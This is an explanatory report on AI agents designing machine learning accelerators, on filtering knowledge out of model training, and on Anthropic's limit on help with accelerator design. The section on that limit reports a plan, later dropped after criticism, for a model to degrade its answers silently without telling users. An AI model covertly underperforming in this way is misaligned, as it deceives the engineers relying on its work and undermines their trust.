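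The file also fixes what the tool may change. FAST leaves a network's accuracy untouched and does not try smaller number formats. MEDEM assumes 8-bit weights. Both treat the network as given, as a designer working from a trace must. For the tool to search over changes to the network or its number formats, someone would have to add a measure of the network's quality to the requirements. Shen and colleagues warn that any such test is only a proxy, and that a candidate that scores well may still fail in use.

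## AI agents that design accelerators from a written brief

FAST and PRIME choose settings within a chip plan that engineers have already drawn up. AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out long tasks, can write the whole circuit from a page of text. Today's agents know a lot about machine learning, but their briefs and test reports help show where that knowledge mattered.

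The most useful record is *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), by Krishna, Krishna and Chin of Verkor, a company that builds AI for chip design. The paper includes the briefs for four circuits. The times in the table are calculated from Verkor's figures, which are relative to an earlier 12-hour job.

| Circuit | What Verkor supplied | What the agents checked it against | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption core | A short brief | A standard encryption library | about 48 hours |
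| 32-bit floating-point adder | A few lines | The number library NumPy | about 9 hours |
| All-reduce unit for a network switch | Detailed instructions and the code of an existing switch | Simulated network traffic | about 4 hours |
| VerTQ, a language-model accelerator | A one-page brief, a research paper and reference software | The reference software and data from a real model | about 80 hours |

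### An encryption core and an adder

The encryption core runs AES, a standard cipher. Verkor asked for the highest possible throughput and said that power and area didn't matter. The agents built a circuit that accepts a new 128-bit block every clock cycle. That gives 128 gigabits per second at 1 GHz on an FPGA, and would give about 410 at 3.2 GHz in a 7-nanometre process.

The two versions perform the AES substitution step differently. Krishna and colleagues credit the agents with this choice, but the brief had already said that the FPGA method would be too slow in the 7-nanometre process and suggested splitting the step into many short stages.

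For the adder, Verkor eventually asked for 800 MHz, and the agents reached 896 MHz. They tested it on 918,000 pairs of numbers.

Neither job requires knowledge of machine learning, and both have exact answers. A single wrong bit in the output means the circuit is wrong, so the agents could check their own work without considering how the results would be used.

### What VerTQ does

VerTQ compresses the KV cache with TurboQuant, a method that Google announced in March 2026. Krishna and colleagues say this makes the cache 4.3 times smaller, or about 3.7 bits for each 16-bit number. The 2.6-gigabyte cache in the earlier example of an 8,000-token conversation would shrink to about 0.6 gigabytes.

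TurboQuant replaces each number in a key with a 3-bit code and adds one bit that describes the remaining error. It uses a different version for the values, because attention multiplies keys by the query but only averages values.

The circuit sits between the processor and the memory, and calculates attention in the FlashAttention manner without first decompressing the cache. According to Krishna and colleagues, this takes 16 times fewer multiplications in the innermost loop. One way to get such a saving is to group numbers that share a code. Suppose the query is 5, 2, 1, 4 and the codes in the key stand for 0.5, 2, 0.5, 2. There are two ways to multiply them:

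- one by one: 5 × 0.5 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 0.5 + 4 × 2 = 15
- grouped by code: (5 + 1) × 0.5 + (2 + 4) × 2 = 15

Grouping takes two multiplications instead of four. A 3-bit code has only 8 possible values, so a list of 128 numbers would take 8 multiplications instead of 128. An engineer could find this shortcut from the operation's specification alone.

### Who decided what

Verkor's brief named the FPGA, a clock speed of 125 MHz, the test model (Qwen3-4B) and vLLM, the software that would run the model. It also specified the number of bits in the codes and suggested placing the circuit in front of the memory. The agents designed the architecture, wrote and tested the RTL, and laid out the circuit. The right-hand column uses this reference's five kinds of knowledge.

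| Decision | Made by | Knowledge it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Compress the cache with TurboQuant | Google's researchers and Verkor | Error tolerance |
| Use 3-bit codes, plus one bit for keys | Verkor | Error tolerance |
| Calculate attention for one query at a time | Verkor | Operation specification |
| Use 16-bit arithmetic where possible and 32-bit where necessary | The agents | Error tolerance |
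| Fit the exponentiation unit to typical values | The agents | Workload profile |
| Spread the circuit over three of the FPGA's four dies, with few slow connections between them | The agents | None |

People had therefore made the riskiest decision, to store the cache in so few bits, before the agents began. The agents still had to make smaller numerical decisions, which took up much of their debugging time.

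### The exponentiation unit

Softmax first subtracts the largest attention score, so an engineer can tell from the formula that every exponent is zero or negative. How far below zero the exponents usually fall depends on the model, and this matters because a polynomial approximates the exponential well only over a limited range. The table compares two versions of the standard Taylor series, 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + x⁴/24 + x⁵/120, one stopping after the third power and the other after the fifth.

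| Exponent | True value | Third degree | Fifth degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.6065 | 0.6042 | 0.6065 |
| −1 | 0.3679 | 0.3333 | 0.3667 |
| −2 | 0.1353 | −0.3333 | 0.0667 |

For an exponent of −2, the third-degree polynomial gives a token a negative weight, which makes no sense in an average. Even the fifth-degree polynomial is off by half. A circuit that has to handle such exponents therefore needs another step, such as splitting off the whole-number part as FlashAttention-4 does.

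Verkor's agents built a fast unit for the values that occur in softmax, then found that its polynomial for negative exponents was sometimes too inaccurate. They replaced it with a fifth-degree Taylor polynomial and used Horner's method, which nests the terms so that evaluation takes only five multiplications and five additions.

The agents had knowledge of language models, but they may not have needed it for this unit. They had data captured from Qwen3-4B, and a histogram of the exponents would show which range to cover. A domain-restricted AI could use the same histogram, but it would lack the background to judge whether other models or longer conversations produce different values.

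### Which discrepancies to accept

Because VerTQ mixes 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, its results differ slightly from those of the reference software. Any of these differences might have come from a bug, so the agents traced each one to its cause and usually found a reasonable trade-off between accuracy and cost. Krishna and colleagues add that inputs containing unusually large numbers may produce larger differences.

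An engineer could settle part of this question without knowing anything about language models. Rounding to 16 bits changes a number by at most about 0.05% in the normal range, whereas a 3-bit code has only eight levels, so one 16-bit rounding adds little to the error that Verkor had already accepted by using 3-bit codes. But that comparison doesn't show what happens when errors pass through dozens of layers, and Krishna and colleagues report no score for the model's answers.

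The largest test by Krishna and colleagues ran data through all 36 layers of Qwen3-4B, but with only 64 tokens of context, because they had few simulation servers. Compressing the cache is most valuable in long conversations, and a context of 32,000 tokens would be 500 times as long. The tests also ran in simulation. The agents used design software to map the circuit onto an FPGA, but Krishna and colleagues report no run on a physical board. They estimate that a manufactured chip would occupy 5.7 square millimetres in a 16-nanometre process.

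VerTQ is still good evidence that agents can turn a machine learning paper into a working circuit design. The agents probably didn't copy the design, since Krishna and colleagues knew of no earlier hardware for TurboQuant. But VerTQ is an imperfect model for using a domain-restricted AI, because the paper and software that Verkor supplied are about compressing data for AI models, and the system would learn from them some of what its developers had withheld.

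### Adding up gradients in a network switch

Verkor wrote a very different brief for the all-reduce unit. When many accelerators train one model together, each calculates gradients from its own examples, and all need the total. A network switch can add the gradients as the messages pass through. If four accelerators send 0.5, 0.25, −0.125 and 1, the switch returns 1.625 to each of them.

The instructions specify the packet format, the number of adders, when to start a new total and which traffic goes first. They also specify 16-bit bfloat16 inputs and 32-bit running totals. Bfloat16 can represent only even numbers between 256 and 512, so if the switch kept its total in that format and added 1 to 256 three times, the total would stay at 256. A 32-bit total reaches 259, which becomes 258 when the switch converts it to bfloat16 at the end.

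The agents finished in about four hours, used a fifteenth of the tokens used for VerTQ, and tested the result on about 23,000 simulated packets. Only one sentence in the brief mentions that the unit would add up gradients in an AI cluster, and the agents would have had the same circuit to build without it. This is the clearest case of a brief replacing the designer's knowledge, because an engineer who had never heard of training could build hardware that speeds it up. However, the brief had to be much longer, and the people who wrote it had already designed most of the unit.

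### Redwood

In August 2026, the start-up Architect Labs announced Redwood, an accelerator meant for robots, drones and similar machines. The company said that two human architects wrote the specification, and that its AI system then took less than two weeks to write the RTL, the tests, the firmware and the programs that run on the chip.

A small version, Redwood Nano, runs on an AMD FPGA at 250 MHz. It answers one request at a time using open models such as Qwen, and Architect Labs showed it working at a chip design conference. Architect Labs projected how the design would perform on an 8-nanometre process by scaling its FPGA measurements, then compared the result with measurements of a Jetson Orin Nano, NVIDIA's small computer for robots. It expects 1.75 times the throughput at 1.9 times lower power, or about 3.4 times the performance per watt. In *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, Peddie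 (2026) finds the project useful to chip companies but describes it as still "a prototype and a projection".

The AI system in Redwood also fitted the models to the chip and adjusted the hardware and its programs to each other, so it worked directly on the workload. Human knowledge of machine learning was therefore less separate from the AI's engineering than the division of labour suggests. How much the AI had to decide about number formats or memory depends on how detailed the specification was.

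Architect Labs says it can usually turn a changed specification into newly tested hardware within 48 hours. At that speed, the people writing the specification could try an idea on a real model and use the results to revise it several times a month. They could learn by experiment much of what a designer would otherwise need to know about the model in advance.

### Jalapeño

OpenAI's Jalapeño, a chip for running language models, is a much larger project, and its developers describe AI's contribution only in general terms. OpenAI (2026) reported in June that the chip went from initial design to tape-out, when a finished design goes to the factory, in nine months. It credited its models with accelerating "parts of the design and optimization process". Broadcom (2026), which implemented the design in silicon, gives the same account and also attributes the speed to its own expertise and close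 work between hardware and software teams.

OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that AI explored possible implementations, shortened the cycle of designing and testing, and optimised the arithmetic circuits, which let the team fit more computing power on the chip. Optimising a circuit without changing what it calculates need not require knowledge of machine learning, as AlphaEvolve's work on the TPU showed.

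People seem to have supplied most of the knowledge about language models used in the design. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware programme, says the design drew on "detailed insights" from the company's researchers about the programs, memory traffic and patterns of use that matter most. OpenAI also used its plans for future models, which gave it a workload forecast that no outside designer could make.

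AI contributed more once the chip existed. OpenAI's coding agent helped engineers add three models that weren't in the original plan, and within two months all three were running well. For selected attention and mixture-of-experts steps, AI-written programs ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts.

The nine months are weak evidence of AI's effect. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* puts the usual time at one and a half to two years, but gives Broadcom's reuse of existing circuits as another explanation for the shorter time. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) dates the start of design work to the middle of 2024, so the whole project took longer than nine months. The finished chip does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput as the NVIDIA systems OpenAI chose for comparison, but this doesn't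 show how much of the design was AI's work.

### Agents that measure the program themselves

An agent can also start from a program instead of a specification. In *A3D*, Nallathambi, Knight and colleagues (2026) give a team of agents the source code of a scientific application and a typical job to run. The agents find the functions that take the most time and record their inputs and outputs. They then rewrite those functions so that design software can turn them into circuits. One agent repeatedly reduces the number of bits used for each number and checks that the application still works correctly.

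Nallathambi and colleagues tried this on programs for molecular dynamics and quantum chemistry. The agents obtained an operation specification, a workload profile and some information about error tolerance from the code and one job. A domain-restricted AI could follow the same steps with a language model's code. It would find the slow functions easily, but deciding how few bits the numbers could use would be as hard as it was with 4-bit formats.

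### How well researchers have tested agents on AI chips

Tests of agents that design AI accelerators are few and small. Shen and colleagues surveyed the use of language models in hardware design in November 2026 and found that evaluation on AI accelerators "remains scarce". They name Design Conductor 2.0 as the most direct example.

The most demanding tests are of general-purpose processors. *CHIA* (Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that connects agents to professional design tools. A processor that agents had modified completed a standard test suite of more than 25 trillion instructions. But the five case studies cover a general-purpose processor, simulators and a compiler, so they don't show how agents would handle an AI chip.

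Samartha and colleagues used the same framework for SparseCraft. On the neural-network layer whose weights were mostly zero, the agent's best designs scored 2.07 and 2.14 times as high as the best configuration based on published expert practice, on a measure that combines speed, energy and area. Each run allowed 15 full evaluations, and random search with the same limit didn't match the expert configuration on this measure. The agent had help from its instructions, which included the measured overheads of several techniques and hints about what tends to work.

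The agent's designs were closely fitted to one layer. When Samartha and colleagues ran them on a layer of the language model BERT, they did only 1.16 and 1.18 times as much work per watt as the unmodified accelerator. A design the agent had made for the BERT layer did 4.43 times as much. The expert configuration did 3.44 times as much, so designing from general good practice worked better than designing from a profile of the wrong layer.

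This gain came from the positions of the zeros, not from any understanding of the network. Samartha and colleagues filled the matrices with made-up values and required every output to match exactly, so the agent could not trade accuracy for speed. They ran each experiment once, in simulation.

*ArchEval* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 20 design problems, some of them about accelerators. When the agents could try their ideas in a simulator, all four matched or beat the reference designs overall. When they had only a written description of the workload and the constraints, three fell below the reference designs. The fourth scored 1.21 times as high as the reference designs, but only 15% of its performance predictions passed the benchmark's test. Agents that know machine learning still depend heavily on measurement, so a domain-restricted AI with a good simulator might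 do better than a well-informed agent without one.

According to the benchmark paper, a search within a narrow set of options would not naturally produce some of the biggest advances in chip design, including low-precision arithmetic and sparsity.

### The same task with less context

No study appears to have given an agent the same accelerator task both with and without the machine learning context. A few experiments have removed other information.

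*Toward Agentic AI for the 6G Physical Layer* (2026), a study of AI agents in signal processing for mobile networks, repeated two of its design tasks without giving the agents technical documentation. The agents still completed both tasks, using 29% fewer tokens on one and 7% more on the other. On the first, they worked out the necessary mathematics unaided. Each case was run only once, so these differences in token use could easily be chance.

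In *Agentic Design Space Exploration for Joint Hardware Configuration Selection and Mapping*, Yarramneni, Selvam and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to configure an existing Intel chip rather than design a new one. The agents decided which part of the chip should run each step. In one test, they received the names of the steps but not the graph showing which steps depend on which. The score measures the quality of the range of trade-offs between speed and energy that the agents found.

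| Program | Score with the graph | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| ImageBind (several types of input) | 0.758 | 0.647 |
| Spoken questions about images | 0.839 | 0.733 |
| HRNet (human poses) | 0.977 | 0.976 |
| Depth Anything V2 (distances in images) | 0.489 | 0.484 |

The graph helped with the two programs in which separate chains of steps can run at the same time. A trace such as Chakra's would include the graph, so an agent could have it without learning what the steps were for. Removing the record of how long each step took lowered the score on all four programs.

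*AgentDSE* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to the missing one. An agent chose the hardware settings and the order of calculation for one layer of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network. It saw the names and units of everything it could change in one version of the task, and only numbered settings and a score to minimise in the other.

| What the agent saw | Energy × time (lower is better) | Simulations needed |
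|---|---|---|
| Names and units | 7.70 | 29 |
| Numbers only | 7.79 | 71 |

Without the names, the agent needed 2.4 times as many simulations and found a design that was about 1% worse. An earlier method designed for this kind of problem reached 7.75 with about 1,125 simulations. So for a well-defined task with a fast simulator, losing that context made the search slower but hardly affected the quality of the design.

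The test was harsher than only withholding knowledge of machine learning, because it also hid what the hardware settings meant, which a domain-restricted AI would be allowed to know. But it was much milder in another respect, because the underlying model had learnt about neural networks and accelerators in training and kept that knowledge when the labels were removed from one task. The experiment also covered a single layer with a fixed calculation, so the agent never had to judge how much error the network could tolerate.

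## Withholding machine learning knowledge, or help with accelerators, from AI models

To produce a domain-restricted AI, developers would have to keep machine learning out of its training, not just hide the labels in a single task as the AgentDSE experiment did. Researchers have done this with other subjects, in fairly small models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has taken a less drastic step. Its models know about AI chips, but since June 2026 it has limited the help that Claude Fable 5 gives with designing them.

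### Filtering the training data

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Data filtering removes a subject from that text before training. Developers can instead try to erase knowledge of the subject after training, which is called unlearning, but a short period of further training usually restores it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep models from learning facts related to biological weapons. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Their filter has two stages:

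1. A program looks for keywords, which a language model compiled from about 24,000 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in, which was the case for more than 90% of them.
2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, reads the remaining documents and decides which ones to drop.

In the main phase of training, O'Brien and colleagues didn't use the classifier and removed every document the keywords caught, 8.4% of the total. In the final phase, which used more specialised text, they tried filtering with keywords alone, which removed 9.4% of the documents, and with the classifier as well, which removed 5.0%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

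The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the target subject when they had to judge each possible answer separately. They did about as well as an unfiltered model on general tests covering law, history, physics and everyday reasoning. They still resisted learning the missing material when O'Brien and colleagues trained them on 300 million tokens of it, while safeguards added after pretraining failed more than ten times sooner.

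### A filtered model with the facts in its prompt

O'Brien and colleagues also wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked the models each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models performed well, as did the unfiltered one. They could use facts in the prompt about a subject they had never learnt.

A filtered model that can learn from an abstract how a virus behaves can presumably learn from a chip designer's brief that 4-bit numbers are accurate enough. But the biology test was much easier than designing a chip. O'Brien and colleagues wanted questions that a layperson could answer trivially from the abstract, so the test measured reading comprehension. An engineer has to combine the facts in a brief with a great deal of other knowledge over thousands of steps. Most of that other knowledge concerns hardware, though,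 and a filter aimed at machine learning would be meant to leave it in the training data.

Circuit breaking, a form of extra training that scrambles a model's internal activity whenever the text concerns a forbidden subject, made the filtered models much worse at using the abstracts. In chip design, developers would have trouble deciding what should trigger it. An operation specification for an AI chip reads like linear algebra, and a model that couldn't process linear algebra properly would be bad at engineering work.

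O'Brien and colleagues see this weakness as an advantage for companies that keep their models' weights private. Such a company could give a database of the missing facts only to trusted users. Similarly, the people who write a domain-restricted AI's briefs would decide whether it works on AI chips.

### Removing single words

Dropping a whole document often removes text on other subjects too, because one document often covers several. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead, aiming for a model that knew biology but not medicine. A classifier marked the medical tokens, and the training program either ignored the model's errors on those tokens or replaced the tokens with a blank.

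Replacing the tokens left the largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, able to predict medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. The models also scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

Even a 7,000-fold slowdown might leave a very large model with quite a lot of knowledge of the filtered subject. If developers trained one with 10²⁶ operations and the factor stayed the same, it would be as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with 1.4 × 10²² operations, roughly enough to train 8 billion weights on 300 billion tokens. An unfiltered model of that size can answer many medical questions. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, so the factor might be higher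 at that scale, but their largest model was far smaller than the ones that now design circuits.

### Storing a subject where it can be deleted

Data filters miss some of the documents they target and flag others that are off the subject. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were on the subject. They also worry that larger models learn more from each example, so the few documents a filter misses could matter more.

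Their alternative, knowledge localisation, reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. When a training example is labelled "biology", the program updates only the reserved weights. Unlabelled examples about biology also tend to change mainly those weights, because they already hold related knowledge. After training, the developers set the reserved weights to zero.

Shilov and colleagues first tested this on a model with 64 million weights and children's stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learnt from about 1 million tokens. They then removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. The method removed more biology than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge, and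 it needed about 5–6% more computation.

A single training run of this kind produces two models, one with knowledge of the subject and one without. A company could therefore keep the model with machine learning knowledge and use the other for chip design. Shilov and colleagues expect the model without that knowledge to share a weakness of filtered models, which can still use facts supplied in their prompts.

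### Training against the subject

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medicine out of the training text, but after every 50 ordinary training steps they added one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. They then measured how much medical text each model needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. Models with about 1 billion weights needed 2.09 million tokens with this method and 0.10 million with filtering alone.

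100,000 tokens is about the length of a short book. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood training on far more, 300 million tokens, but the two tests measure different things. O'Brien and colleagues asked specialist questions, whereas Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted the wording of medical papers. Part of that skill is probably vocabulary and style, which a model can learn quickly without learning many facts.

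Glarou and Jaggi also measured the damage to other subjects. The table gives the increase in the models' error on exam questions, compared with a model trained on everything.

| Method, at about 1 billion weights | Medicine (unwanted) | Biology (wanted) | General subjects (wanted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Filtering tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 |
| Unlearning after filtering | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 |
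| DETER | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 |

General knowledge hardly suffered, but with either kind of filtering, the damage to biology was about a third of the damage to medicine. With DETER, it was about a seventh. Subjects close to the withheld one are therefore most at risk, and for machine learning these include several that a chip designer needs.

### How separable machine learning is

None of these four experiments removed knowledge of machine learning. The researchers chose biology, medicine and Spanish partly because they could identify the relevant text and test the result. Machine learning would probably be harder to isolate.

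The mathematics of machine learning is also taught in other subjects. A statistics textbook might show how to fit y = w × x to a single observation, x = 2 and y = 6. Starting with w = 1 gives a prediction of 2, which is too low by 4. The slope of the squared error is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so subtracting 0.1 times the slope raises w to 2.6 and the prediction to 5.2. Another step raises w to 2.92 and the prediction to 5.84. A neural network learns in the same way, except that it can have billions of weights and needs a method for finding all the slopes at once.

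A filter that removed this example would also remove much of statistics and engineering optimisation. Chip designers use the same methods to choose transistor sizes or arrange components. If the filter left the example in, the system would learn the basic idea of training.

Shilov and colleagues tested a similar choice on Wikipedia. A strict filter that dropped chemistry, medicine and environmental science along with biology removed more biological knowledge than one that dropped biology alone. But it also made the model worse at the other three subjects, and for a given loss in those subjects, the narrower filter removed more biological knowledge.

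A second difficulty is that recent writing about chips often discusses machine learning too, so filtering out whole documents that discuss it could remove a large part of what engineers have learnt about chips in the past ten years. NVIDIA's descriptions of its GPUs since 2017 discuss matrix units at length, and those units exist largely because of neural networks. Researchers studying high-bandwidth memory, on-chip networks and low-precision arithmetic now commonly use language models as test cases. Some design tools, such as AlphaChip, are themselves neural networks, so even an explanation of how to place components on a chip may involve machine learning.

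Filtering by token would preserve more, since it could delete the words "neural network" and "attention" from a description of a GPU and keep the details of the circuit. But the circuit reflects knowledge of the workload. If every mention of AI were removed from a description of NVFP4, a reader would still learn that a major company builds multipliers for four-bit numbers. Someone must be getting useful results from such coarse numbers, or the company wouldn't sell the chips. A designer can therefore learn about error tolerance from published hardware specifications.

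A simple alternative is to train the system only on text from before a certain year. A cutoff at the start of 2012 would exclude AlexNet and transformers, but it would also exclude high-bandwidth memory chips, which first appeared in 2013, and the manufacturing processes that chips use today. The text would still include the main algorithms for training deep networks, which are decades older.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works well for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, and poorly for general tendencies such as toxic language. If so, some knowledge of machine learning should be fairly easy to remove, such as the best learning rate for a large transformer or the way DeepSeek balances its experts. These are specific facts that a model is unlikely to guess. But the general idea of adjusting numbers to reduce an error appears in so many documents that removing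 it may be impractical.

A filter could therefore make a system much worse at redesigning AI models without removing its knowledge of what AI chips contain. The filter would do more to stop the system from improving training methods than from designing hardware, so whether it is enough depends on what it is meant to prevent.

### Working out what developers withheld

A model can also infer a missing fact from scattered, indirect evidence. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a language model only on distances between an unnamed city and known ones. When asked, the model could identify the city as Paris, although no training example named it. The ability was unreliable, particularly in smaller models and with more complicated patterns.

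Rathi and Radford recount that GPT-2 learned some basic French although its developers trained it on English documents, some of which quoted a few words of French. This is one reason they filter tokens, because a document filter cannot deal well with one French sentence in an English article. They also point out that a model may still learn something about a forbidden word if it sees the word in context, even when the training program ignores the model's errors on that word. Replacing the word with a blank avoids this.

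O'Brien and colleagues wrote false documents about the biology they had filtered out of their models' training data, hoping to confuse the models further. Training on these documents often raised the filtered models' scores instead. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the concepts to guess better on multiple-choice questions.

Chip specifications could provide similar scraps of information. One chip might have a large grid of multipliers, another might double the number of circuits for exponentials, and a third might add memory faster than most programs need. From enough specifications, a capable system might conclude that many customers run a program made of large matrix products and exponentials that tolerates a lot of rounding. It could then propose a sensible successor to today's AI chips by continuing the trends. Working out how to train a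 language model would take many more steps, and the system couldn't check its ideas without running experiments.

The Paris experiment doesn't show how far a system would get with chips. The model already knew of the city and only had to recognise it from new evidence, whereas a system that had never encountered neural networks would have to invent the concept. But the risk that it would succeed grows with its ability, and a domain-restricted AI is useful only if it is very able.

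### Anthropic's limit on accelerator design

If knowledge is so hard to remove from a model, a developer can leave it in and withhold it. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released a new model in two forms, Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of vetted partners and Claude Fable 5 for the public. Both have the same weights, but Fable 5 has more safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), these cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model, and the development of frontier language models. The card's three examples of the last category are "ML accelerator design", pretraining pipelines, and the infrastructure for training on many machines.

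Anthropic's stated reason for the technical limit is that its model could help other developers build equally powerful and risky AI without comparable safeguards. More broadly, it worries about speeding up AI development, though it says it is unsure how serious this risk is. Its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models, but it argued that a technical limit also works on those most willing to break the terms.

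Anthropic wants to keep other companies from using its model's knowledge, whereas the developers of a domain-restricted AI would want to keep the knowledge from the AI itself. A safeguard that checks requests does little to achieve the second aim, because Fable 5 still knows that AI companies want large matrix units and fast memory. This could influence its advice on a general-purpose processor even if nobody mentions AI.

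How much the limit slows competitors depends on how much the model could have helped them. The System Card reports that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing Anthropic's own researchers, and that the company saw no sustained doubling in its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. Later evidence suggests the model could help more than this implies. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, transcribed a video for investors in which Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown says Mythos got Claude running on AMD's GPUs in three days. Moving to a new kind of chip had previously taken dozens of engineers months. Brown was promoting the company, and the work was software rather than chip design, but it removed one of the main obstacles to using an unfamiliar accelerator.

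### The invisible version

At first, Anthropic planned to limit this help without telling users. Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively, because Anthropic would alter the prompt, adjust the model's internal activity or add a small retrained component. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Willison objects specifically to a model that silently corrupts its answers about accelerator design.

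Most of the criticism was about the secrecy. Critics told Fortune (2026) that a tool should either do what the user asks or make clear that it won't. This matters especially in engineering, because a test would expose a circuit that gives wrong answers, but a circuit that works and is 20% slower than it could be looks like an ordinary design. An engineer would have no way of knowing that the model had withheld help, and might spend months building on the result.

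Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the plan "shockingly hostile", and that critics feared for academic research. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who builds open AI models, asked why AI research did not get a visible safeguard like those for biology and cybersecurity. Because of this difference, he suspected that Anthropic had a commercial motive and was protecting its lead.

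Anthropic changed the policy the next day, telling Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would visibly go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company apologised and said it had made the wrong trade-off. In its explanation, which Willison reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, it said a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it must be robust. It said an invisible one could be narrower and ready sooner, with very few false alarms.

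That answered Lambert's question about the classifier, though he wrote that it did not fully restore trust. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category.

### Who should hold back

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, objected to the limit itself, arguing that Anthropic's policy contradicted its stated aim. If the company with the best model wants to slow down AI that improves AI, he said, it should stop using that model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. He argued that this would keep the frontier where it was "by definition" and spread power more evenly. Howard doesn't want a slowdown himself.

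His proposal wouldn't necessarily stop the frontier from advancing, because a competitor with access to the best model could use it to build a better one. But he is right that the limit applies only to outsiders. Anthropic used Mythos to move Claude onto AMD's chips, which is close to the kind of work it restricts for others. Its policy can slow competitors and may keep powerful AI with a company that takes more care, but it can't slow AI development at Anthropic.

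### An adder, a memory controller and a matrix unit

The limit on accelerator design remained after the change. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page that also covers Fable 5.1, still lists it and adds writing kernels for "certain non-standard chips". A kernel is a program that performs one operation, such as attention, on a particular chip. It is less clear whether the limit applies to Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions the model's cybersecurity and biology safeguards in its introduction, but not accelerators.

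Anthropic's apps normally switch a flagged conversation to an Opus model and notify the user. Opus models also have knowledge of accelerators, so the user may still get help, though from a weaker model. Companies that connect to Claude through their own software get a refusal with a reason, unless they have arranged for another model to take over. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns that harmless machine learning work can also trigger this refusal. As of September 2026, Anthropic counted this refusal category among those with the fewest false alarms.

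Anthropic gives examples of what it restricts rather than a definition, and most parts of an accelerator are also needed in other chips. Of the jobs that Verkor gave its agents, the floating-point adder could go into almost any processor, while VerTQ exists only to run language models. Other parts are harder to classify as either general-purpose or specific to AI.

| Part of a chip | Uses outside AI | What would make it specific to AI |
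|---|---|---|
| 32-bit adder | Nearly all processors | Nothing in the circuit |
| Memory controller | Any chip with external memory | Tuning for the way a language model reads its weights and KV cache |
| Matrix unit | Scientific computing and graphics | Very large grids and low-precision formats |
| Multiplier for 4-bit numbers with shared scales | Very few so far | Almost everything about it |

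Adder design should be the easiest to allow. Restricting it would affect every chip company and provide almost no protection, because engineers have known how to build good adders for decades.

A memory controller's circuit matters less than the reason for its settings. A controller that is good at long, regular reads suits language models, but also video processing and many scientific programs. To tell an AI project from the others, a safeguard would have to assess the project as a whole. Anthropic's checks cover files, search results and anything else the model reads, as well as the user's latest message. This gives them more evidence, but the documents around a request for an ordinary part could also cause a switch.

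Matrix units are the most natural feature on which to base a restriction, but scientists use them too, and the Ozaki scheme gives scientists a reason to want low-precision ones. If Anthropic restricted help with all matrix units, it would turn away people designing chips for weather models. Restricting help only with units that support AI's number formats would affect fewer of these people, but the distinction would weaken as scientists adopted the same formats.

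A broader restriction blocks more ordinary engineering, but a narrow one leaves most of the work on an AI chip unrestricted, because most of that work lies outside the central calculation. Developers filtering training data for a domain-restricted AI would face the same choice when deciding whether a paper on memory controllers for AI chips was about memory or machine learning. If Anthropic's safeguard draws the line in the wrong place, the company can adjust it within days, as it did in June. Developers who filtered out too much or too little would have to retrain the model.
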